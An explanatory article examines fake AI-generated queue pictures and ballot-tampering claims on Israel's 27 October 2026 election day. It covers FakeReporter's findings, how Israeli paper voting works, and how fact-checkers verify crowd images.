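# Fake Queue Pictures and Ballot-Tampering Claims on Israel's 2026 Election Day

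## What does a reader need to know about the 2026 election and how Israelis vote?

On 27 October 2026, Israelis elected the 26th Knesset, the country's 120-seat parliament. During voting, AI-generated images of crowds at polling stations in Arab towns appeared on social media, along with reports that people were systematically spoiling ballot slips, the printed papers Israelis vote with. FakeReporter, an Israeli non-governmental group that tracks disinformation and fake accounts, documented these and other false items the next day. Likud, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's party, meanwhile claimed that Arab parties had stolen the election. To judge these claims, a reader needs to know who was running, how ballots are physically handled, and who is present when that happens.

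### The parties and the result

The vote was the first Knesset election held on schedule since 1988, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem. It ended a term that had included a bitter fight over the courts, the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the wars that followed. Netanyahu led a bloc of Likud and four religious and far-right lists. His main challenger was Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief who led a new party, Yashar. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, ran a joint list with Yair Lapid called B'Yachad ("Together"). The two main Arab-led lists were the Joint List, which China Daily's *Israel officially announces election results, confirming opposition majority* (2026) describes as a coalition of three parties, and Ra'am, the Islamist party of Mansour Abbas. Israeli commentators usually count these two separately from the "opposition bloc"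 around Eisenkot.

Polls pointed to a close race. Three days before the vote, an AFP dispatch in The Straits Times, *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026), described the two blocs as neck and neck. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026), most television polls had shown the opposition bloc ahead, Yashar as the largest party, and Likud with far fewer seats than it eventually won.

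Both camps had already been using AI-generated material openly. The AFP dispatch describes a birthday video for Netanyahu, posted by Eisenkot, in which a synthetic Hamas fighter sends greetings from a tunnel. In a video Netanyahu posted in July, Eisenkot refuses a hug from a young man in an "Israel unity" shirt and embraces Abbas instead. Other clips from Netanyahu's camp showed Jewish opposition politicians pulling off masks to reveal Arab candidates. Few viewers can have mistaken these videos for real footage, but an AI-generated image of a queue is easier to believe because people expect to see queues outside polling stations on election day.

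The count left both blocs short of the 61 seats that make a majority.

| List | Leader | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Likud | Benjamin Netanyahu | 27 |
| Otzma Yehudit | Itamar Ben-Gvir | 7 |
| United Torah Judaism | Ya'akov Asher | 7 |
| Shas | Aryeh Deri | 6 |
| Religious Zionist Party–Zehut | Bezalel Smotrich | 6 |
| *Netanyahu's bloc* | | *53* |
| Yashar | Gadi Eisenkot | 21 |
| B'Yachad | Naftali Bennett | 12 |
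| The Democrats | Yair Golan | 8 |
| Yisrael Beytenu | Avigdor Liberman | 7 |
| *Opposition bloc* | | *48* |
| Joint List | Yousef Jabareen | 11 |
| Ra'am | Mansour Abbas | 8 |
| *Arab-led lists* | | *19* |

National turnout was 77.9%, against 70.6% in 2022. Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026) reports that on 30 October the election authorities put the total at 5,716,665 votes, of which 25,887 (less than 0.5%) were invalid. Later checks changed the totals by a few hundred votes but did not change the seat allocation.

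The whole country is a single constituency, so a list's seats depend on its share of the national vote. A list needs 3.25% of the valid votes to enter the Knesset, which in 2026 meant just under 185,000 votes. Excluding the roughly 300,000 votes for lists that missed this threshold, there were about 45,000 votes for each seat.

### From the booth to the central tally

Israelis vote by choosing a piece of paper, without marking it. The ballot has no boxes to tick, according to Anglo-List's *How to vote in Israel elections*, a guide for English speakers.

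Voters enter the room one at a time and show an identity card, an Israeli passport or an Israeli driving licence. According to the Times of Israel's *Voting guide*, written for an earlier election, officials will accept no other document. The officials find the voter's name on the voters' roll and hand over an empty blue envelope. The booth has a tray of white slips behind its screen, with one stack for each list. Nefesh B'Nefesh's *The Israeli Elections*, a guide for immigrants, explains that every slip has a party's name and its symbol of one to four letters. Yashar's three letters in 2026 spelled the Hebrew word for "way". The voter seals one slip in the envelope, leaves the booth, and drops the envelope into a box in front of the officials.

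Some people, including soldiers, hospital patients, prisoners and diplomats abroad, cannot vote at their own polling station. They use what Israelis call double envelopes. The voter seals the slip in one envelope and puts it inside a second one that identifies the voter, so that officials can check that nobody has voted twice. These votes are counted last.

When voting ends, the people who ran the polling station open the ballot box and count the slips there. They record the result in a written protocol, which goes with the ballot box and envelopes to the headquarters of one of some 20 regional committees. The figures then go to the Central Elections Committee, which runs Knesset elections. Its staff and outside lawyers review the results before they become official. In 2026 the review took six working days. The ynet reporter Amir Ettinger (אטינגר, 2026) writes in *הוועדה הודיעה רשמית* that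 about 250 public-service lawyers worked alongside the committee's staff and examined the protocols of 9,069 of the 12,018 regular polling stations. When they saw a need, they also checked the slips and the voters' rolls.

Israel deliberately uses paper ballots. *From Cyberattacks to Rockets* (Elhadez-Barak, 2026) reports a briefing in which Naomi Binyamini of the Central Elections Committee argued that a cyberattack could do far more damage to an electronic system, and that the public has little trust in digital voting. By the committee's figures, voting on paper takes 250 tons of paper for ballots, 12 million envelopes and about 18,000 boxes.

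The system also has a weak point in the tray of slips, because hundreds of voters use the same stacks in turn, each alone and out of sight. Where each voter gets a fresh ballot paper, a torn or scribbled-on paper affects only that voter. In Israel, one person can pocket a stack, hide it under another, or write on the top slip, and the next voter finds a party missing or its slips marked. To that voter, an accident or a stack that nobody has refilled looks much the same as sabotage. Because the screen protects secrecy, nobody can say who did it.

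Complaints are a normal part of an Israeli election day, and the parties have good reason to publicise them. The Jerusalem Post's *Yemina ballot slips replaced with New Right slips from last elections* describes an earlier case, in which a spokesperson for the right-wing Yemina list said that a polling station in Hadera had the wrong slips in the tray and called it "a serious attempt at voter fraud". The slips were left over from the election a few months before, which could indicate fraud but fits a mistake, such as somebody opening an old box, at least as well.

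With three dozen lists and more than 12,000 trays, a few such stories will be true in any election, and a true story from one booth cannot show that anyone is tampering across the country. The scale matters here too. An average regular polling station took in fewer than 450 votes in 2026, so a seat was worth about a hundred entire polling stations. (The last seat to be allotted can turn on far fewer votes than that, which is one reason why officials take single complaints seriously.)

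### Who runs the vote

The Central Elections Committee works under the Knesset Elections Law of 1969. A Supreme Court judge chairs it, the Knesset's factions supply its members, and a permanent professional staff prepares for elections (Israel's State Comptroller, 2025). Justice Noam Sohlberg, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, was chair in 2026.

Parties have unusual weight on the Central Elections Committee. *The Central Elections Committee*, an Israel Democracy Institute explainer published before the vote, says that every faction of four or more Knesset members gets one representative for every four, and smaller factions get one each. The committee therefore reflects the balance of power in the outgoing Knesset. For the 2026 election it had 31 members, of whom 18 came from the governing coalition and eight were sitting members of parliament. A smaller presidium consists of the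 chair and one representative each of Likud, Yesh Atid (Lapid's party), Shas and National Unity (the alliance around Benny Gantz's Blue and White). The Institute would like to replace the committee with an independent authority like Canada's or Australia's, mainly because a political committee with a coalition majority does little for public trust. But the bias it worries about would favour the government. Anyone who claims that the election machinery worked against Netanyahu has to explain how it did so when his own coalition had a majority on the committee.

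Party nominees make up each polling-station committee, which oversees the voting and counts the slips. At least three factions must have a member on each committee so that rivals watch each other. The parties pay these members with money that the Central Elections Committee provides. The law lets a party list without a member on a particular committee send an observer, who can watch and point out defects but has no part in decisions.

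Two kinds of non-party official work alongside them. The polling-station secretary, who must have had no party affiliation for three years, handles registration and the protocol. Election-integrity inspectors watch for irregularities, report them to a control centre during voting, and may film with body cameras under conditions that the Central Elections Committee sets. The committee introduced the inspectors in September 2019, after a controversy over cameras in polling stations at that April's election. The Institute expected more than 10,000 inspectors in 2026, one for every polling station.

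For years, committee members and observers at polling stations had used apps such as Elector to tell campaign headquarters who had voted, so that activists could urge the rest to vote. On 4 August 2026 Sohlberg barred this on privacy grounds, so a campaign could no longer learn whether a particular supporter had voted. Likud asked for a reversal but did not get one. Instead, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported, Sohlberg decided that the Central Elections Committee would publish turnout for every regular polling station at least four times during the day, for all parties equally. This let campaigns and the public follow turnout in any Arab town during the day.

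### Why Arab turnout matters so much

Arab citizens are about a fifth of Israel's population, and their turnout varies far more between elections than that of Jewish citizens. Across the four elections between April 2019 and March 2021, turnout ranged from 44.2% to 62.9% in Arab localities and from 71.9% to 73.2% in Jewish and other localities, according to figures from Israel's Ministry of Education. An unexpected change in turnout on election day is therefore most likely in Arab towns.

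Netanyahu rejects a government with the Arab parties, so the 61 seats he needs for a majority must come from the other parties. The Arab parties held ten seats in the outgoing Knesset, according to Globes' *Count complete* (2026), so a majority without them required 61 of the other 110 seats, or about 55%. In 2026 they won a record 19, which raised the requirement to 61 of 101, or just over 60%. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of those 101 seats, more than half, but was still eight short of a majority.

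The opposition also has difficulty forming a majority. It has 67 seats with the Arab lists and 48 without them, and several of its leaders had ruled out governing with them or relying on their votes. i24NEWS's *Israel completes vote count with Netanyahu’s bloc short of a majority* (2026) reported that Golan favoured a partnership, while Liberman refused to serve with either the Arab parties or Netanyahu. The Arab lists can still influence who gets the first attempt at forming a government without joining one, because the president consults every faction before choosing. The Jerusalem Post's *Isaac Herzog receives Knesset election results, Sohlberg warns of danger to democracy* (2026) noted that their 19 recommendations would put Eisenkot well ahead of Netanyahu. President Isaac Herzog chose Eisenkot first, on 8 November.

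This explains why queues in Arab towns mattered politically. Netanyahu wrote on election day that if his supporters did not wake up, they would get "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi", who is another leading Arab politician. Cornwell (2026), in *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel's election*, reported that Arab leaders called the tactic racist. A picture of a long queue in an Arab town gave right-wing voters who had not yet voted a reason to go, and those who already suspected fraud could take it as evidence.

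### Timeline, 27 October to 4 November 2026

- **27 October, morning.** Polling stations open.
- **27 October, 2 p.m.** Turnout reaches 44.9%, as Graham-Harrison (2026), in *Israel's Netanyahu resorting to racist scare tactics in last-ditch effort*, reported.
- **27 October, during the day.** Netanyahu posts warnings about Arab turnout. The false queue pictures and the reports of tampering circulate.
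- **27 October, 10 p.m.** Voting ends and broadcasters publish exit polls.
- **28 October.** FakeReporter publishes its findings. After partial results, Likud makes its stolen-election claim.
- **29 October.** The count ends, double envelopes included. By now the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, is investigating suspected foreign funding on Sohlberg's instruction.
- **30 October.** Shortly after midnight the Central Elections Committee releases the full distribution of seats, subject to checks.
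- **4 November.** The committee's presidium approves the results by three votes to none, with Likud and Shas abstaining, according to Eichner (2026), in *Herzog receives official election results as Eisenkot looks set for first shot*. The full committee approves them too, and Sohlberg hands them to Herzog.

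## What did FakeReporter report, and what do its figures mean?

On 28 October, while officials were still counting votes, FakeReporter published its findings on false and misleading items from election day. It estimated that the items had received more than 3 million views in total. There is no particular reason to doubt that figure, but most of the views came from a single post, and the total doesn't measure how many people believed what they saw.

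### The organisation

Activists started FakeReporter in 2020. The New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter* traces it to that year's protests against Netanyahu in Jerusalem, where a far-right mob attacked Achiya Schatz, later a co-founder, while he was live-streaming. The police told him they needed hard drives, although the footage was publicly available online, and Schatz concluded that they could not deal with digital threats. Three activist organisations ran the project jointly at first. It then became a separate charity with seed money from the New Israel Fund, a US-based organisation that funds progressive groups in Israel.

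FakeReporter describes its method as a combination of "professional intelligence experts and an online crowdsourced research platform". Members of the public flag suspicious posts. Trained experts then work out whether an item is real, publish their conclusion on social media and report the post to the platform hosting it, according to Michigan Public (2023), an American public radio station. At the time the group had 15 full-time staff and more than 3,000 volunteers.

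Much of the work is finding out where a picture came from. During one round of fighting with Iran, viral posts claimed that Iran had downed an F-35 fighter and captured its pilot, an Israeli woman. Ynetnews' *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts* describes how the FakeReporter researcher Tal Hagin traced the explosion in the posts to a picture from 2024 and the "pilot" to a Chilean naval aviator. Once someone has found the original, anyone can repeat the check. An AI-generated picture has no original, so judging it requires other evidence.

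The group has mostly exposed networks of fake accounts and online incitement. In its first year it tracked hundreds of group chats in which people planned violence against Arabs, according to the New Israel Fund's *fakereporter*. Schatz later told The Jerusalem Post that the group had exposed more than 50 foreign influence operations in three years. Technology companies have also investigated at least one of its larger cases, a covert Israeli campaign that used fake accounts to influence American lawmakers. They said the campaign did not appear to gain traction online, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Amichai Chikli, the Israeli minister whose ministry was said to be behind the campaign, denied the reports.

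The founders' politics are public. Schatz used to be communications director of Breaking the Silence, which publishes soldiers' testimony about Israel's conduct in the occupied territories. His co-founder Ori Kol also founded Mehazkim, a digital movement that the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media* describes as liberal-leaning. The Sigrid Rausing Trust's grantee profile, *FakeReporter*, identifies a second funder, which gives its money through the New Israel Fund.

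Critics on the right object to the Fund's support for anti-government protests. The Jewish Press' *New Israel Fund Admits Financing the Anti-Netanyahu Government Protests* (2023) quotes an email, first reported by Channel 14, in which the Fund took credit for helping to pay for a large demonstration in Tel Aviv. In World Israel News' *New Israel Fund reveals string of donations to anti reform protest groups*, Matan Peleg of the right-wing organisation Im Tirtzu accuses the Fund of acting against the majority of Israelis. These complaints are about funding and don't challenge FakeReporter's individual findings. Selection is a more serious worry, because a group can be right about every item it publishes and still look much harder at one side.

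FakeReporter's work during the campaign gives a mixed picture on that point. In September it exposed more than 100 AI-generated profiles that posed as Israelis and promoted Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party, Otzma Yehudit (Ettinger, 2026, *Ben-Gvir's secret online army*). But the accounts also attacked Ben-Gvir's partners on the right, so Netanyahu's camp had reason to welcome the exposure. Ettinger's Hebrew article, *עם יותר מ-100 בוטים* (2026), quotes one account describing Channel 14 as something like Netanyahu's mercenaries.

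FakeReporter has also found foreign accounts on both sides of the argument. An Iranian operator created a Facebook fan group for Naama Lazimi, a left-wing member of the Knesset, and thousands of Israelis joined it, according to Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media 'sleeper cells' trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. An account called "Daniel Omer" wrote that Netanyahu and his wife would end like the Ceausescus, the Romanian ruling couple executed in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters shared this as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter linked the account to an Iranian operation, according to Ifrah (2026), in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*.

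This makes it hard to dismiss the group as an arm of the opposition, though it doesn't prove that the group is even-handed. Either way, the election-day findings have to be judged on their evidence.

### The items in the report

Raphael Kahan of ynet (קאהאן, 2026) reported the findings on the day they appeared, in *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that weren't, slips that weren't spoiled"). He wrote that politicians, online influencers and media channels had spread the misleading material. The last row of the table comes from a separate warning FakeReporter posted on X the same day.

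| Claim or item | Source | Platform | Views | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses of voters at a polling station in Sakhnin, an Arab town | Channel 14 report, shared by Netanyahu | X | Over 2 million | AI-generated image |
| Somebody is spoiling the slips of right-wing parties | Channel 14 report, shared by Netanyahu | X | Hundreds of thousands | No evidence of systematic spoiling |
| Ra'am brought a truck with 8 million shekels in cash for voters | Anonymous channel "Israel News Without Censorship" | Telegram | – | Baseless |
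| Sheikh Tarif told the Druze to vote Likud | Account "Meluchadim News" | X | – | False, and refuted before |
| Use of Shiri Bibas's image | – | – | – | Listed among the misleading items |
| Accounts linked to Iran | – | – | – | Suspected foreign interference |
| "Illogical" turnout in Arab towns points to fraud | Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, and other government supporters | – | – | Unfounded |

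The verdicts in the right-hand column are of different kinds. "AI-generated" is a positive finding about a picture. The verdict on the slips comes from the Central Elections Committee, which said that a comprehensive check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling and that it was dealing with isolated incidents immediately. Some slips could still have been spoiled, so Kahan's headline is stronger than the committee's statement. "Baseless" is a weaker verdict still, because it means that nobody has produced evidence for the claim.

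Kahan also describes the posts about Arab turnout as an "orchestrated" scare campaign. He reports that Netanyahu shared the Sakhnin item and that coalition lawmakers and media figures amplified it, but people who want the same outcome often share the same post without coordinating. Showing orchestration would take further evidence, such as shared instructions.

The report drew attention for its AI-generated pictures, but many of the falsehoods it lists didn't need AI. The slip item used a photograph of a crumpled slip, the truck story used only words, and the Tarif story changed the meaning of a real message. Schatz had made a similar point on the eve of the result, in an interview summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said that the problem went beyond deepfakes, and that the campaign's most widely shared conspiracy stories included false ones about Arab citizens.

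### The truck, the sheikh and Shiri Bibas

The truck story appeared on an anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers. It claimed that senior figures in Ra'am had led a truck loaded with 8 million shekels in cash, to be handed out to voters in envelopes.

The story's details look odd. In 200-shekel notes, the largest in circulation, 8 million shekels is 40,000 notes, which would fit in a big suitcase, without any need for a truck. At one note per voter, the money would reach 40,000 people, fewer than the roughly 45,000 votes behind each Knesset seat in 2026, and Ra'am would have had no way of knowing how they voted. This doesn't show that the story is false, since people do commit inefficient crimes, but it seems to include a truck because a truck is easy to picture. Anyone who tells such a story has the burden of producing evidence, such as a witness, a photograph or an envelope.

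Telegram matters here because 65 per cent of Israelis use it, according to Israel Internet Association data cited in an Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR) article on FakeReporter's monitoring of messaging apps. But a channel's follower count is a poor guide to how many people see a particular message, because some followers never open the channel and a forwarded message can reach many people outside it.

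Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif is the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority. An X account whose name plays on "Likud" reported that he had instructed his community to vote for the party. The story distorted an old message in which Tarif thanked Netanyahu for helping the Druze in Syria, which is neither an endorsement of Likud nor an instruction to vote for it.

The Tarif story also differed from those about Arab crowds and Ra'am's cash, which gave right-wing Jewish voters something to fear. It gave Druze voters a supposed instruction from someone they respect. The story had already circulated and been refuted, so whoever ran the account either did not check it or did not care that it was false. Old falsehoods are well suited to election day because a correction has only a few hours to reach voters.

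Kahan's summary lists the use of Shiri Bibas's image among the report's main findings, along with the pictures that Netanyahu spread and the network linked to Iran. Gunmen abducted Bibas and her two small sons, Ariel and Kfir, from Kibbutz Nir Oz during the attack of 7 October 2023, and all three died in captivity. Their faces became some of the best-known images of that day.

"Use of her image" could mean a synthetic likeness, an invented quotation beside a real photograph, or a genuine photograph in a campaign message, among other things. Many Israelis would find any of these offensive, but only some would be false, so an item like this doesn't clearly belong in a total that people read as a measure of false information.

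### What 3 million views amount to

The Sakhnin post had more than 2 million of the "more than 3 million" views, or about two thirds if the figures are taken at face value. Both numbers are rounded down, so the true share could be anywhere from half (2 million out of nearly 4 million) to around nine tenths. The slip post added several hundred thousand views. If it had 500,000, the two Channel 14 reports that Netanyahu shared accounted for roughly five sixths of a 3-million total, and everything else in the report had about half a million views.

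The headline number therefore mainly measures the reach of one prime minister's posts. Without the Sakhnin post, the report's total would have been about 1 million. The number doesn't show that many falsehoods each reached a large audience. The prime minister's role is arguably worse than that, because a head of government has a duty to check claims before posting them, and the people behind an anonymous Telegram channel feel no such duty.

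X counts a view when it displays a post to a logged-in user, even if the user scrolls past in half a second. Someone who looks at the post on a phone and later on a laptop adds two views. The total also includes views by journalists checking the picture, opponents mocking it, readers in other countries, and people who saw the post after voting ended at 10 p.m., too late for the picture to send them to a polling station.

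The 3 million total counts views rather than people, so it doesn't show that four in ten of the roughly 7.3 million Israelis who could vote saw something false. Estimating the number of people requires dividing the total by the average number of times each person saw any of the items, which nobody outside the platforms knows. If that average was three, the total represents a million people. The items' audiences probably overlap a lot, because many of those who saw Netanyahu's post about queues also follow him closely enough to have seen his post about slips.

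In other ways the total is too low. When people repost a claim as a screenshot or copied text, its view count restarts from zero or there is no count at all, and nobody can add up what people shared in private WhatsApp groups. Views on X also leave out people who saw the same claims only on television. The number of people reached could therefore be higher or lower than 3 million.

The choice of items matters at least as much. FakeReporter added up the views of the items it chose to document, and another equally reasonable list would give a different total. On election day, for example, the Joint List accused Netanyahu of using an AI-generated picture that he said was from Rahat, a Bedouin city in the south, according to EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026). Counting Rahat and Sakhnin as one item or two could change the total considerably.

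The queue, slip, truck and Tarif items all helped the right, or were meant to. This may have been true of most false material that day, or FakeReporter's staff and volunteers may notice that kind more readily. Adding up views does not show which explanation is right. That would require counting every false item in a fixed body of material, whichever side it helped.

In *"The Seventh Eye" Investigation* (2026), Oren Persico (פרסיקו) of The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media watchdog, counted hundreds of instances of false political narratives in television broadcasts from June and July. Channel 14 accounted for more than half, but channels not aligned with Netanyahu also appeared in the count. Persico had to decide what qualified as false. But because he counted across channels over a set period, his figures, unlike FakeReporter's one-day list, can support a statement about Channel 14's share.

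In an Israel Internet Association survey before the vote, reported in Calcalist's *AI Enters the Israeli Election*, about 71% of Israelis said they had come across election-related fake news frequently or occasionally, and about 15% said they had not seen any. The survey counts people rather than the number of times a post was displayed. But respondents could only report fakes they recognised, so someone who took the Sakhnin picture for a real photograph would not have counted it. Some respondents will also have counted true stories they disliked.

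## Which pictures of queues were fake, and how is that known?

The most viewed item in FakeReporter's report included an AI-generated image of a crowd, supposedly at a polling station in Sakhnin. Other election-day reports describe a picture from Rahat, but it is unclear whether that one was also fake. Real queues formed in many Arab towns that day, so the claim of crowding could be true even though the Sakhnin image was fake.

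### The picture and the post

Channel 14 reported "unusual crowding at polling stations in the Arab sector", and Netanyahu shared the report on X. According to Kahan, the accompanying picture appeared to show masses of voters at a polling station in Sakhnin, a town in the Galilee. FakeReporter's researchers concluded that the scene was entirely fabricated with an AI image generator. Their finding doesn't show who made the picture, or whether Netanyahu or anyone at Channel 14 knew it was fake.

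Netanyahu had shared the picture by 4:47 p.m. Israel time (14:47 UTC), when Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) appeared. Voting continued until 10 p.m., leaving more than five hours in which the picture could still affect who voted.

The message was old. i24NEWS's *Netanyahu revives 'the Arabs are flocking' warning* (2026) notes that he had used the phrase in an election more than a decade earlier. Likud's supporters could also spread the message without a picture. Witnesses told Cornwell that people in cars with Likud flags drove through Jerusalem playing the Islamic call to prayer and telling others to vote because "Arabs are voting".

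AI-generated crowd scenes aren't always deceptive. EconoTimes illustrated its article about the accusation with an AI-generated image of Netanyahu, and elsewhere on its site it used a generated scene of voters at a ballot box in Jerusalem. The captions identify both as AI images. The Sakhnin picture was a problem because it circulated as a scene from a particular town on election day.

### Sakhnin, Rahat or both

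The accounts disagree about where the picture was supposedly taken. FakeReporter places it in Sakhnin, in the north. According to a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, relayed by EconoTimes, Netanyahu described a crowd outside a polling station in Rahat, in the south, and the Joint List called that image fabricated. Cornwell, writing for Reuters, mentions an image that Netanyahu said showed Arabs, including women in niqabs, waiting to vote, but doesn't name a town.

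The Arabic-language news site Sonara (2026), in *قيادات عربية تحذّر من فجوة التصويت والمشتركة تتهم نتنياهو بنشر صور مضلّلة*, describes a post about exceptional crowding with several pictures, which the post attributed to Sakhnin and to the Negev, the desert region where Rahat lies. If this account is right, two reporters looking at the same post could easily have named different towns.

According to Sonara, the Joint List alliance said that one of the pictures was AI-generated. The site doesn't specify which one and says it could not verify the accusation independently.

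That leaves three possibilities. The Sakhnin picture may have been the only fake, in which case Anadolu named the wrong town when it reported the accusation. Both pictures may have been fake, with the Joint List objecting to one and FakeReporter examining the other. Or there may have been a single crowd picture that people described in different ways, although Sonara's use of the plural makes this less likely.

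The first reading seems the most likely. FakeReporter was looking for this sort of thing, and if it had found two fabricated crowds in one post, it would have had good reason to publicise both. A news agency could also easily attach the wrong caption to a picture on a busy day. But this argument relies on what FakeReporter would probably have done, and a copy of the original post with its captions would be enough to overturn it.

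The niqabs are only weak evidence of which town the picture was meant to show. Face veils are more common in the Bedouin towns of the Negev than in the Galilee, so Cornwell's description fits Rahat slightly better. But an image generator asked for a crowd of Arab voters may include niqabs whichever town the user has in mind.

A BBC investigation found that Netanyahu had used "fake" pictures to warn of heavy turnout for the Arab parties, according to Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (2026). Sakhnin is the only town in that report's keywords, which supports FakeReporter's account. The plural "pictures" might mean that the BBC found more than one fake, but headline writers use plurals loosely.

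There were probably two pictures. The one from Sakhnin was AI-generated, and it is still unclear whether the one from the Negev was real.

### A real photograph with a new meaning

On the same day, Netanyahu shared a photograph of Joint List politician Ahmad Tibi standing beside a bus. Tibi had posted it himself days earlier. EconoTimes, citing Anadolu, reports that Netanyahu linked the bus to transporting voters and cited reports of long queues in Arab towns.

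The photograph was genuine, and only its supposed date and purpose were false. A viewer who checks Tibi's hands for signs of AI generation will find nothing wrong, and may end up more convinced than before. Finding the earlier post exposes this sort of falsehood, and takes a minute or two if somebody thinks to look.

Video can mislead as well as pictures can. In *שלוש פעמים פרסם ״דסק התחקירים״ של ״עד כאן״ וערוץ 14*, Dor Zommer (זומר, 2026) followed a clip from a polling station in Rahat that Channel 14 and Ad Kan, a right-wing activist group, published three times, each time with a different story. Observers from Likud and the Religious Zionist Party had given the clip to the channel. The versions differed on which party's behalf someone had supposedly offered a bribe.

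Relabelling a real picture takes less effort than fabricating one, and is in some ways safer for the person doing it, who can truthfully tell critics that the picture is real. That defence was not available for the Sakhnin picture once people had recognised it as AI-generated.

### How to check a picture of a crowd

Suppose a volunteer flags a picture of people queuing outside a school, with a caption that names an Arab town. The checker starts by looking for the earliest and largest copy, because every screenshot and repost loses detail that most of the later checks depend on.

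Then the checker looks for visible errors. In a crowd these tend to be in the background, where faces merge, an arm has no body attached, or a shadow falls the wrong way. Signs are also worth checking because those at an Israeli polling station should have legible Hebrew and usually Arabic, whose letters change shape depending on the letters next to them. But image generators have improved a lot, and real photographs can look wrong too, since heavy compression will distort many of the faces in a picture of 200 people.

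People are not very good at recognising AI-generated images. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 participants in an online quiz. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They did best with portraits and much worse with landscapes, including city scenes. A picture of a crowd in a street is arguably closer to a landscape, because no single face is large enough to study.

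The checker next runs a reverse image search, in which a search engine looks for other copies of the picture and for similar pictures. This works well for pictures like the Tibi photograph, where an older copy exists and its date shows that the picture is old. It can also show that a "queue in Sakhnin" is really a queue in another country. A newly generated picture has no older original, so the search will usually find only reposts. Finding only reposts is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because a real photograph taken ten minutes ago has no older copies either.

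Comparing the picture with the real place is slower but often much more informative. Polling stations are mostly in schools and other public buildings with known addresses, and a town of about 30,000 people like Sakhnin has a limited number of them. The checker can compare the gate, the windows, the slope of the street and the hills behind with street-level and satellite pictures, or send the picture to a teacher who works there. If no polling station in the town looks like the one in the picture, the caption is false, however the picture was made. This test works only if the caption names a place small enough to check, such as Sakhnin. The Negev, which covers more than half of Israel's territory, is too large.

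The picture file may contain evidence. Some cameras and image generators attach Content Credentials, a signed record of what device or program made a file and what happened to it afterwards. The signature makes the record hard to forge, so a record showing that an image generator made the picture is close to proof that it is fake. A missing record is very weak evidence either way, because screenshots don't copy the record and social networks often remove it from uploaded pictures.

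Watermarks are harder to remove. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes the pixels of pictures from Google's own models. People can't see the pattern, but software can find it, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. A SynthID check won't flag a picture from a model that uses a different watermark or none.

Finally, the checker can run the picture through an automated detector, a program trained on many examples to distinguish generated pictures from photographs. Detectors that do well in laboratory tests often do badly on real-world pictures. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested publicly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online during 2024. The score can be read as the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For image detectors,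 it fell by 45% compared with earlier tests, which would take a detector from close to 1 to not far above 0.5. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Those fakes are now two years old, and detectors may well do worse on pictures from newer generators if they have not been trained on such pictures.

Even a decent detector can mislead people who use it to screen everything on a feed. If a detector catches 90% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, then in a set of 1,000 election-day pictures, 20 of them generated, it would flag 18 fakes and 98 real photographs. About five out of six flags would be wrong. The same detector is far more useful for checking a picture that already looks doubtful for other reasons. If that picture had a 50% chance of being fake beforehand, a flag would raise the chance to 90%.

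### How good the evidence against the Sakhnin picture is

It isn't known which of these methods, if any, FakeReporter used on the Sakhnin picture. When Kahan reports the verdict, he attributes it to a check by the group's researchers but doesn't describe the check.

A verdict of "completely fake" is much more useful if readers can repeat the work. A detail such as "no school in Sakhnin has this gate" would have let anyone in the town confirm it. Without one, readers have to rely on FakeReporter's record.

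FakeReporter's verdict is still very likely correct. The group has professional staff for this work, and it was publicly accusing a prime minister who could have badly embarrassed it by producing the photographer. The BBC's finding also supports the verdict. The Joint List's accusation is weaker evidence, because the alliance was running against Netanyahu and its complaint may have prompted FakeReporter to examine the picture.

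Neither EconoTimes nor Sonara includes a reply from Netanyahu, Likud or Channel 14 in its report of the accusation. A useful reply would include the original camera file, the photographer's name, or another picture of the same queue from a different angle, which dozens of people in a real crowd of that size could have taken with their phones.

### The queues that did exist

By early afternoon, people were reporting long queues in Arab towns across the country. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election* (2026) describes an urgent appeal to Sohlberg from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, a human rights group that had received reports of unusually slow processing and long queues from numerous places. The article lists 16 of these places, including Rahat, Tel Sheva, Tamra, Tira and Kafr Kanna. Sakhnin is not on the list, but it may still have had queues. The article also carries a Reuters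 photograph of people queuing to vote in Taibe.

In Segev Shalom, a Bedouin town in the Negev, about 200 people were reported to be waiting outside a high school. Police and Border Police officers kept them out, saying they needed to manage overcrowding, but according to the report only a few voters were inside.

Somebody who wanted a picture of Arab voters in a long queue could have sent a photographer to any of a dozen towns. It isn't clear why anyone would generate one instead, but speed and convenience seem the most likely reasons. Typing a prompt takes seconds, and the person can make the queue look as crowded as they like.

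Netanyahu presented the queues as a sign that Arab citizens were voting in alarming numbers. The association suspected that someone might be deliberately slowing the vote, in which case the same queues were keeping Arab citizens from voting.

You can't tell from a queue alone which of them was right, because its length depends on how fast officials work as well as on how many people come. An average regular polling station took in fewer than 450 votes over about 15 hours, or roughly 30 an hour. Officials who need two minutes per voter can just keep up. If they need three, they get through 20 an hour, and the queue grows by ten people every hour even with no extra voters. Voters also arrive unevenly, so a station can have a long queue after work and none at 3 p.m.

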